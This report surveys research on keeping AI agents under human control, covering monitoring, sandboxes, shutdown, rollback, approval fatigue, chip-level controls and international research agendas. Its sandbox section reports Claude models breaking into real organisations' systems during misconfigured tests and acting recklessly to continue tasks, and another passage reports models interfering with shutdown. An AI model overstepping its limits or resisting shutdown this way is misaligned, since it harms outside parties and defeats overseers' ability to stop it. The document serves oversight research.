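A good monitor will also miss any harmful actions in activity it does not cover. If it catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions in the activity it covers, but covers only 70 per cent of all activity, it catches at most about two-thirds of all harmful actions. OpenAI says it monitors the full trajectories, including chains of thought, of Astra and similar models during internal development and use.

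Outsiders cannot check this from the statement alone. To assess internal use, they would need developers to disclose at least which unreleased models their staff use, what those models can access, how much of the models' activity is monitored, and what has gone wrong. Little of this would reveal how to build a competing model, although the existence of a stronger model may itself be a commercial secret.

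## What must be solved so that people can stop, correct and contain AI systems?

When a monitor flags a bad payment, someone still has to stop it before the money has gone. Suppose an invoice agent starts making ten £200 payments a minute to the wrong accounts. If the monitor takes 15 minutes to raise an alert and a manager takes another five to stop the agent, the company loses £40,000 (10 × 20 × £200). It can reduce that loss by reacting faster or by limiting what the agent can do in 20 minutes.

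### Taking control and handing it back

Engineers describe control as a loop of measuring what a system does, comparing it with what it should do and correcting the difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps sensing, decision-making and intervention, and each can fail separately. In the example above, sensing took 15 of the 20 minutes, so a faster off switch would have saved little time.

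ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, is the most detailed standard on the subject. It requires a controllable system to show its state to a controller, which may be a person or another system, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Control passes from one controller to another when the first releases a set of "control points", such as switches or commands, and the second takes them over. The handover does not itself change what the system does.

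Suppose a manager wants to take over the payment queue from the program that normally schedules it. The manager first needs to know which payments have been sent, which are waiting and which are half finished. The scheduler then releases the queue, and the manager takes control and confirms having it. The manager orders a hold on all payments only after that, and then checks that the hold worked. To hand control back, they go through the same steps in reverse. If the scheduler releases the queue too early, nobody is in charge of it, and if the scheduler never releases it, the two may give conflicting orders.

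ISO/IEC also separates safety from success. A system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed, but it may still be in a safe state, meaning one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. An uncertain state counts as unsafe. This rule is hard for AI to meet because designers can't list every state of a system built on deep learning.

### How much can one operator govern?

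W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives a mathematical limit on control, the law of requisite variety. Picture a table with a row for each kind of trouble, a column for each response the operator can make, and an outcome in each cell. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. With nine kinds of trouble and three responses, the operator can't hold the results to fewer than three outcomes, because each response produces a given outcome for only one kind of trouble. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the minimum is *r*/*c*. In logarithms, this becomes

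*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(troubles) − *V*(responses)

where *V*, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. If only one outcome is acceptable, the operator needs at least nine responses.

The limit is less strict if one response deals equally well with several kinds of trouble. If each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*), which is one outcome when *k* is three. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference article, calls this effect buffering. A daily payment limit is a buffer because it makes many different faults about equally harmless, so it may help an operator more than several new buttons would.

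Ashby also showed that a regulator can control no more than it can communicate. One of the book's exercises describes a general whose enemy's manoeuvres can vary by 10 million bits a day. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The general's ten signallers can together send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of what full control would need. By the same measure, a clerk who approves or rejects one action every 30 seconds supplies at most 960 bits in an eight-hour day.

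*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that occasional audits cannot be the only check on agents that keep choosing new courses of action, but acknowledges that this is an application of the law and not a proof. Nobody has counted the kinds of trouble an agent can cause, and a company cares far more about some kinds than others. The law does support the division of labour in *The CASE Framework* (2026), where machines handle the variety while people set the boundaries and answer for the consequences.

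### Limiting what an agent can reach

The simplest boundary is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task requires. An agent that books invoices needs to read purchase orders but not the payroll. Ordinary software does the same job every day, so its permissions can stay fixed. But an agent's task changes as it works, and nobody can fully predict what an open-ended task will require. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more access, and busy users are tempted to grant everything at once. Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records. A company that can easily check 20 tools individually would also have to check the 190 pairs they form.

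A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files an agent can change and which networks it can reach. Both restrictions are necessary, because an agent with an open network connection can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change system files may be able to open a connection.

This year's break-ins during cybersecurity tests show how a sandbox can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, and Anthropic published a fuller account of four in September. In the tests, Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's computer. Their instructions said there was no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was misconfigured and connected to the internet. In seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, models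 got into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A simple precaution would be a program inside each sandbox that keeps trying to connect to outside systems and ends the test if it succeeds. Other controls were also weak. The earliest incident was in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it, and Anthropic only found it in August. In that incident, the model broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

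The models' own behaviour, the second safeguard, also failed. Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing the task. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers reran parts of the test with unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the test, it took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and records.

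Better isolation would not have prevented every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. Many useful jobs need internet access, so the harder research problem is how to let an agent use part of the internet without harming the rest.

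### Stopping halfway

Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 supplier records from an old database to a new one. It copies each record and then deletes the original. After 60,000 records, an operator notices a fault and presses stop. The agent stops as instructed, but this leaves 40,000 suppliers in the old database and 60,000 in the new one. The payment program still reads the old database, so the company can't pay most of its suppliers. If the operator switches the program to the new database, the company can't pay the other 40,000.

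Database engineers handle part of this problem with transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or none do. A single transaction for 100,000 records might lock the database for hours, so it may be better to reorder the work. The agent could copy all the records, keep the copies up to date, check them, and then switch the payment program to the new database in one step. It would delete the originals a week later. An operator who stopped the agent at any point before the switch would still have a complete, working database.

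A programmer who designs a migration in advance can choose safe stopping points like these. An agent that plans its own steps may pass through states that nobody has considered, and making such agents reliably stoppable is an open problem. Giving operators more than one kind of stop is a partial answer. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, for example, first slows the agent's use of tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. A full shutdown must also disable any sub-agents, scheduled jobs and passwords that the agent has created, or they will remain active after it stops.

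The stop also has to work if the agent does not cooperate. In some controlled experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Some researchers see this as an early warning, because a system will do worse at almost any goal if someone switches it off. Others attribute much of the behaviour to contrived scenarios and conflicting instructions. A model that has been told to finish a task may treat a shutdown as an obstacle, even if it has no general tendency to preserve itself. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents.

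Engineers can build a safer off switch without settling this dispute. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. If the switch cuts off the agent's computer or its access to the bank, the agent's motives matter much less.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent does not reverse its actions. Google Cloud has suggested "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can undo each group together. This works well for files, but often fails when the actions involve other people. A bank may not return a payment, and a supplier who has read a confidential email will still know what it said. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible for agents that take irreversible actions.

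Undoing an action can also cause damage. If the company goes back to its old database a week after the migration, it loses that week's records, and the agent may pay the same invoices again. Before reversing an action, someone therefore has to work out what has happened since.

The company can delay actions that can't be undone, but the delay has to be longer than the whole control loop takes. A one-day hold on payments doesn't protect against a fraud that takes a clerk two days to spot. Longer holds annoy suppliers, and faster detection lets the company use shorter ones.

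### When people approve too much

Human approval, the other common safeguard for irreversible actions, works only if the person sees the right information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in its details. A manager can reasonably approve "pay the March invoices" and never see that one account number is wrong.

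Showing the manager every payment solves that problem but can leave too little time to check each one. If the agents send 2,000 requests a day, a manager working eight hours has about 14 seconds for each. If nearly all the requests are fine, the manager also learns that approving without looking almost always turns out well. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both told the US standards agency NIST that this "approval fatigue" is a central weakness.

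Research on automation found related problems long before AI agents existed. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 1999, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and accurate instruments. This tendency to defer to a machine is called automation bias. The study used a simulated cockpit, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a company's clerks will miss a bad payment.

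People can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions individually without paying less attention. Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users of its agents let more actions through automatically but also interrupt more often. These users may be moving from checking every step to watching for problems. The data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

The usual remedy is to send reviewers only the riskiest requests. With 100 requests a day instead of 2,000, a reviewer has almost five minutes for each. But, as with staged monitoring, the reviewer never sees the requests that the software wrongly classifies as safe. Companies can also relax the approval rules as an agent builds a clean record, although a short one is weak evidence about rare failures.

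Waiting for approval also delays work, which tempts companies to require it less often. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes pausing only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval. For example, if a payment to a new supplier needs a manager's approval, the agent can keep paying other suppliers. To do this safely, the software must identify which actions depend on each other, which is difficult when an agent changes its plan as it works.

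The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interrupt them, from December 2027 at the earliest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures that no person could realistically have prevented. One way to reduce this danger is to test the oversight itself, because an approval button alone does not show that oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, their mental workload, and whether the system recovers.

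### Controls built into chips

Some limits could be built into hardware, where they are harder to remove. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip or its surrounding equipment that can report on or restrict how people use the chip. For example, a data centre could use the signed statements from secure enclaves described earlier to prove to a regulator or a rival country what it is running, where and on how many chips, without revealing the model. A stricter mechanism would block large jobs that lacked a valid licence.

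Reporting is closer to practical use than blocking, but engineers still have to make it efficient, build it into existing data centres, and protect it from the chips' owners, who have physical access and may want to cheat. Blocking raises a further problem because whoever issues the licences, or anyone who steals the signing keys, can switch off other people's computers.

These mechanisms are coarse. A chip can confirm that it is running an approved model, but not that the model is paying the right supplier. The mechanisms are therefore more useful for enforcing agreements between companies or countries than for correcting a single agent.

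### After the weights are public

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can use nearly every safeguard described so far. It can put the model in a sandbox, hold its payments, switch it off and inspect the activations that commercial providers usually hide. But the developer and the authorities have no such power over other people's copies, which anyone can run without the filters, logs or approval steps. Hardware controls could in principle reach copies in large data centres, but not those on ordinary computers.

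Research has therefore concentrated on what developers can do before release, such as filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the dangerous knowledge as adding safeguards after pre-training did. Nobody yet knows which other abilities developers can limit this way. Filtering is unlikely to work well for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

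Another approach is unlearning, which means trying to remove an ability from a trained model. Casper and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the best tamper-resistant methods withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, which is little work for a determined attacker. Before publishing a model, developers can test how easily an ability returns by retraining a copy for harmful use. Few do so, and there is no agreed way to decide how much effort a realistic attacker would make.

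Researchers are developing ways to trace the source of harmful copies of models whose weights are already public, such as watermarks in the weights or in the text a model writes. Tracing can help investigators after an attack, but it does not stop the copy from running. Protection then depends on measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as repairing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, so defenders may have only that long to prepare after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability.

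## How do international processes arrive at shared research priorities?

Some of the safeguards described so far work only if several countries adopt them. An invoice agent can check an unfamiliar sender against a register only if foreign suppliers have registered their agents. An open-weight model released in one country can run in any other. Scientists and governments have therefore set up international processes to agree on what the evidence shows and what researchers should study next. The *Singapore Consensus* deals most directly with research priorities.

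### From thirteen agendas to one list

By early 2025, companies, government agencies and academics had published their own lists of AI safety problems, often using different terms for the same problem. An eight-member committee set out to merge these lists for a conference in Singapore. Five members worked in North America, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one in Singapore.

The committee started from the first *International AI Safety Report* and 13 earlier agendas, which Song and colleagues list. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each written one, government bodies in Britain and the United States had written two between them, and groups of researchers had written the other eight. Those eight include the paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues that asked for a third of AI research budgets.

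The committee turned this material into a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending the conference. More than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025 to discuss it. The organisers revised the text over several rounds, using written and in-person comments. They published it on 8 May, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The committee's first draft must have shaped the result a great deal, since twelve days is enough time to improve the wording of a long document but probably not to rethink its structure.

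The contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. This made it easier for staff of rival companies and officials of rival governments to work on the same text, but it also means none of those companies or governments has promised to act on it.

The second edition followed the same steps, with the first edition as its starting point. All eight committee members stayed and six more joined, including an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. More than 100 people from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition came out in July. Its list of contributors includes staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, whereas the 2025 list included American AI companies but none of those four.

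### What changed in a year

The 2025 edition had three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them in use. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth, explaining that misuse and malfunctions had grown so much that prevention alone was no longer enough.

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | A short passage at the end of the area on control | A separate area |
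| AI agents | Mentioned under several other topics | Separate topics on safe design, on interaction between agents and on shared infrastructure, plus a companion report |
| Open-weight models | Part of a topic on robustness | A separate topic |
| Evaluation awareness | Brief mentions | A priority for research on testing |
| Metrology, the science of measurement | A separate topic | No heading, though some of its concerns appear under benchmarks |
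| Off-switches | A separate entry | No heading in the main report, but a related principle in the companion report |
| Corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down | A separate entry | No heading |

Much of the new area is ecosystem monitoring, which the first edition classified under control, so it is less of a change than it looks. The larger change is that the second edition pays far more attention to harm that has already happened. Its guide for policymakers has seven headings, including child safety and mental health. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a Unicef finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. They also say that the science of preventing such images is fairly mature, and that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and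 slow adoption. The research priorities therefore include at least one problem whose main solution is not research.

The removals are harder to explain. In 2025, Song and colleagues argued that AI measurement lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision, and called for new ways to quantify risk. Insurers' methods work well for harm with a clear price, such as a stolen payment, but can miss harm that arises when several risks interact. The second edition still calls for reproducible benchmarks and test reports that record the system version and test conditions, but it has no comparable passage on quantifying risk.

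The first edition also included research questions on how to shut down a system that runs on many computers, and how to hand urgent tasks such as driving to a safe backup. The 2026 companion report covers shutdown as good practice. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an agent that plans its own steps can be reliably stopped, so presenting shutdown this way could give the false impression that the research is finished.

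Corrigibility has lost the most coverage. Research on corrigibility tries to build agents that have no reason to resist shutdown, whereas an off-switch that an agent cannot reach protects people from an agent that does resist. The companion report leaves out agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals. The main report still covers ways to supervise and contain such agents, but it no longer has an entry on the more basic question of how to make agents accept correction, so neither report now addresses it.

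Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues explain why they added topics but not why they removed others. A reader cannot tell whether the contributors dropped metrology because they came to think it less important, assumed that other topics covered it, or needed the space. A one-line reason for each removal would have taken little effort and made the second edition much more useful to a funder who had relied on the first.

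### Ten principles for agents

The companion report sets out ten principles for how companies should manage the risks of AI agents now, and groups them by the stage at which they matter most. The main report covers what researchers should study.

| Stage | Principle | What it would mean for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | It can read purchase orders while it matches invoices, and loses that access when it moves on to another task |
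| Design | Traceable identity | It carries a credential that shows which company it acts for and what it may do |
| Design | Auditability | An investigator can reconstruct every payment from its records |
| Testing | Validated deployment | It passes tests suited to its degree of independence before it may pay anyone |
| Testing | Adversarial resilience | It ignores instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice |
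| Testing | Multi-agent stability | A wrong account number from one agent does not spread to all the others |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | It still behaves as it did when the company approved it, despite months of saved notes |
| Operation | Interruptibility | A manager can pause, redirect or stop it, and reverse its actions, using controls it cannot alter |
| Operation | Legibility | A clerk can understand why it made a payment, as well as see that it did |
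| Operation | Human oversight | It waits for a person before it makes an unusual or irreversible payment |

These principles were developed differently from the main report's priorities. Developers' documents and published research were compared with laws, standards and official guidance to find practices that several organisations had adopted or recommended separately. The text was then revised after comments from the conference participants and other reviewers.

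The sources agree most about design. For instance, agencies in Singapore and China give similar advice on least privilege, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all run agents in isolated environments. The sources agree least about teams of agents, where much of the material is proposals and early research. Some developers and governments also share tools. Anthropic has published Petri, a testing program in which one AI agent sets up realistic situations for the agent under test and other models score the results. Anthropic used it in a joint exercise with OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute used it in its own tests.

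Common practice is easier to check than common opinion because anyone can read the documents. But a practice's being common is limited evidence that it works, since developers read one another's guidance and ten companies with the same rule may have copied it from one source. Human approval, for example, is among the most widely recommended safeguards despite the problem of approval fatigue.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call these findings exploratory and list what is missing. For example, nobody has worked out good practice for retiring an agent, which includes cancelling its passwords, ending its background tasks and keeping the evidence that auditors may need. Agents that change through experience are a harder case, because the agent in use may differ from the one that passed the tests.

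### Four other ways to agree

Four other processes bring scientists and governments together for related purposes.

| Process | Who set it up | Who takes part | How they agree | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England | More than 30 writers, and advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | The writers consider reviewers' comments and have the final say | A survey of evidence, without policy recommendations |
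| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The UN General Assembly, in 2025 | 40 scientists and other experts from every region, serving in a personal capacity | The members produce a joint assessment | A preliminary report in July 2026 and a full one due in 2027 |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU, in 2024 | Technical staff of the institutes | They run the same tests and compare results | Reports on joint tests and advice on testing |
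| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Four scientists from North America and China, in 2023 | Small groups of senior scientists, mostly Chinese and Western | They sign a short statement | Joint demands to governments and developers |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides evidence that others can use to set research priorities. Outside specialists review early drafts. Advisers nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organisations then comment on a combined draft. The writers decide which comments to adopt, so no government can block a finding. Governments do have that power in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where they approve each line of the summary for policymakers. The drawback of the AI report's process is that no government has endorsed the findings.

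The United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated an adviser, although many American academics and companies took part. The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. It focuses on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the new UN panel would cover broader concerns.

UN (2026) describes the panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July. It covers seven fields, from education and the economy to human rights and child safety. Reliability shares one of the seven with management and governance, so the panel can give much less space to research on testing and monitoring than the *Singapore Consensus* does. The panel's advantage is its reach, since its members come from every region and governments discussed its findings at a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *AI development may be progressing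 too fast to manage risks effectively* (See, 2026) reports that the panel wants more dialogue between developers, states and scientists.

The institutes in the network reach agreement by testing AI systems together. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU founded the network to develop a shared science of AI testing. China is not a founding member. Several institutes have since jointly tested models in different languages, and in 2025 they tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber risks.

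Smaller groups of institutes also work together. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a web page, summarises a test that the institute ran with its South Korean counterpart. The two institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service and office work, and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle data. An invoice agent might pay the right supplier but include another supplier's bank details in the confirmation, and it would still pass a test that checked only the payment.

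Joint tests can expose disagreements that a drafting committee might hide with vague wording. Suppose two institutes review the same 100 runs and one finds 20 leaks while the other finds 30. They must have judged at least ten runs differently, and they can examine those runs to find out why. They may find that they need a better definition of a leak, which is itself a research priority. This method works only for harms that someone already knows how to test for.

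Leading Chinese and Western scientists issue joint demands mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. In a statement, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund outside research in the same proportion. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai covered emergency preparedness and ways to verify that developers keep to such limits.

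A signature is clearer evidence of agreement than a place on a list of contributors, because the signatory endorses a short text as a whole. Signed statements can also include bolder demands, since scientists who disagree can decline to sign. These statements show what a group of concerned scientists can agree on across a political divide, but they don't reliably show what the whole field thinks.

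These processes are less independent than one might expect from their number. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. He and the other three founders of the Dialogues are all on the 2026 Singapore committee, and those three are also senior advisers to the *Report*. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, is also in the *Report*'s writing group, and the *Singapore Consensus* takes much of its material from the *Report*. When these documents agree, it is partly because the same people wrote or advised on them. The joint tests add more independent evidence because they produce new measurements.

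### What consensus means when nobody votes

The first Singapore conference aimed to demonstrate "substantial consensus", according to the official page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The organisers were therefore looking for agreement among people they had invited. Neither edition explains how they chose whom to invite, or reports a vote, the number of comments, or any proposal that the committee rejected. "Consensus" here probably means that nobody objected strongly enough to keep a topic out.

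An agreed text can include a topic that few of its contributors consider a priority. Suppose that 100 people discuss a paragraph on metrology, and some think it essential while the rest think it harmless. The paragraph stays whether 60 people think it essential or only five do. A funder would want to know which is the case, but readers can't tell from the final text.

People can agree on what to study even when they disagree about the danger. The 2025 edition quotes the *International AI Safety Report* on the chance that humans lose control of AI within several years. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. All three groups can support research on how to measure the risk, even if they expect different results.

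Merging lists makes agreement easier still, because no group has to give anything up. Suppose three groups have five priorities each, of which two are common to all three groups and the rest are unique to one group. The merged list keeps all 11 priorities (2 + 3 × 3). To cut it to five, the groups would have to drop six that at least one of them cares about.

A vote would not necessarily produce a ranking either. Suppose three experts rank three topics as follows:

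| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Testing | Monitoring | Shutdown |
| Expert B | Monitoring | Shutdown | Testing |
| Expert C | Shutdown | Testing | Monitoring |

Suppose three participants rank testing, monitoring and shutdown. Two prefer testing to monitoring, two prefer monitoring to shutdown, and two prefer shutdown to testing. The majority preferences form a cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet showed was possible in the 18th century. Any ranking would then depend on the voting rule. Organisers should still collect votes, because the results would at least show which topics had broad support and which had a few enthusiasts. Researchers have separately surveyed experts in this way.

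The 2026 edition narrows the priorities slightly. Its summary identifies misuse, open-weight models and AI that resists oversight as critical after the past year's events, and warns that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be needed within months. But the summary does not rank its seven policy headings, and the main report has 21 numbered topics at the lowest heading level. A funder with no other guidance would have little basis for giving one topic more money than another.

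By the same count, the first edition had 25 topics, so comment rounds do not always lengthen a list. They do give a lot of power to whoever writes the draft, because participants can easily object to a sentence in it but are less likely to notice that a topic from last year is missing. This may be how corrigibility was dropped without any published argument against it.

The text does include criticism, however. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether mechanistic interpretability offers much that simpler methods do not. They also warn that scalable oversight could help developers build systems too capable for people to monitor. They would probably have left such remarks out if they had only been trying to please every contributor.

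Many people had no part in the discussion. All 14 members of the 2026 committee work for organisations based in North America, China or Singapore. Neither edition lists a contributor from a US federal agency, although several of the leading developers are based in the US. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors came from only some parts of the world and drafted the text in English. They add that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion do not use the internet.

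Wider participation could change the priorities as well as make the process fairer. In a separate exercise that Singapore AISI describes, participants from 14 countries tested AI applications for data leaks in English and in regional languages, and found that the applications protected data inconsistently across languages. People who use AI only in English are unlikely to discover this problem.

The 2026 edition also acknowledges that its contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the research, and that a lack of research may not be the main obstacle to managing the risks. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to make them less likely, but market incentives were not strong enough to make companies act.

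### The case for a common map

Defenders of such documents can reply that a survey of the field is useful even if it doesn't set priorities. A funder who knows the whole field can notice that nobody is working on some part of it. Common definitions also help. If a Chinese laboratory and an American one mean the same thing by "validity", each can make better use of the other's results.

An unranked list may be better than a ranked one if it leads funders to back different approaches. Suppose there are four independent approaches to a problem, one with a 40 per cent chance of success and three with a 30 per cent chance each. If four funders all back the most promising approach, and the extra money adds little, the chance of success stays near 40 per cent. If each funder backs a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7³, or about 79 per cent.

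This argument holds only if somebody keeps hopeless approaches off the list and the funders tell each other what they are backing. The *Singapore Consensus* provides for neither. If the funders don't share their choices, all four may still pick the same popular topic. A public register of who funds what would complement the list.

The meetings may also matter more than the text they produce. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the same document in 2026, while their companies and governments were competing hard. Research priorities are easier to meet about than binding rules, because nobody has to reveal trade secrets or accept limits. Some of the topics are also of mutual interest.

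Singapore's government has since made several proposals that resemble parts of the agenda. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 24 September a minister, Tan Kiat How, argued that countries should cooperate on evaluation and incident reporting even if they regulate AI differently. Two days later, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further at the UN General Assembly. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he thought it was too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (CNA, 2026) adds that he called for common testing standards and possibly a new international body.

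Both editions of the *Singapore Consensus* name shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest. On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). This proposal is the closest match to the agenda, but Singapore also organised the conferences behind the agenda, so the proposal is weak evidence that the document has persuaded anyone else. It would be stronger evidence if other governments joined such a scheme and companies in both China and the United States reported to it.

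## How far do experts and rival countries agree on what comes first?

Funders rarely have enough money for every worthwhile topic, and the Singapore Consensus does not rank the topics it lists. Some researchers have tried to rank them by asking experts. Governments have a further problem, because rival countries may not be able to safely share the research that experts want most.

### Fifty-three experts and 105 areas

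In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers they had used as examples, to rate these areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the respondents worked in universities, and only one reported working mainly for a government.

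Each expert chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area in those fields:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

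O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers and multiplied the two averages to get a score they call "promise", which can be at most 25. They left out 29 areas with fewer than three raters and ranked the other 76. These are the top five, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
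| Testing for abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming (secretly pursuing other goals), situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues count six of the top ten areas as work on better tests for dangerous abilities. Research on groups of interacting agents ranked seventh, eighth and eleventh. Theories about how neural networks learn took the last three places.

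### How firm is the ranking?

The top area ranks first because all three people who rated its importance gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, its promise score would be 4.67 × 4.25, or about 19.8, and it would fall to third. If one of its four tractability ratings had also been a point lower, it would fall to fifth.

Monitoring agents, in fourth place, had nine raters, so its score is firmer. The variance of their ratings, which measures how widely they differed, was 0.50 for importance and 0.44 for tractability. If the nine were a random sample of experts and the two sets of ratings were independent, the standard error of the promise score would be about

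√(4.22² × 0.50/9 + 4.67² × 0.44/9) ≈ 1.4

This gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 16.9 to 22.5, which includes the scores of every area from first place to sixteenth.

Different people also rated different areas, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. If security engineers rate more strictly than test designers, security research will rank lower even if it is just as valuable. Experts may also favour the fields they work in. O'Brien and colleagues were encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, but this is less surprising because the respondents chose their own fields. Future surveys could ask everyone to rate a few of the same areas, which would help researchers correct for strict and generous raters.

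The survey is more useful for comparing broad groups of topics that had more raters. Detecting hidden abilities scored 18.59 with 16 raters, and evaluation methods scored 17.40 with at least 14. Formal verification of AI systems scored only 11.80 with 11 raters. It would have needed about 16 more points across all its ratings to match evaluation methods, so one or two unusual answers cannot explain the gap. However, the experts answered before AI made proofs about software much easier to produce, and they might now rate formal verification as more tractable.

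### Where the experts were divided

O'Brien and colleagues also averaged the variances of the importance and tractability ratings for each area. If experts spread their answers evenly from 1 to 5, the variance would be about 2. These five areas divided them most:

| Research area | Average variance |
|---|---|
| Building AI systems whose design allows proofs of safety | 2.80 |
| Identifying the features and circuits inside a model | 2.56 |
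| Data-centre security | 2.21 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 2.00 |
| Making hardware tamper-proof or showing signs of tampering | 1.95 |

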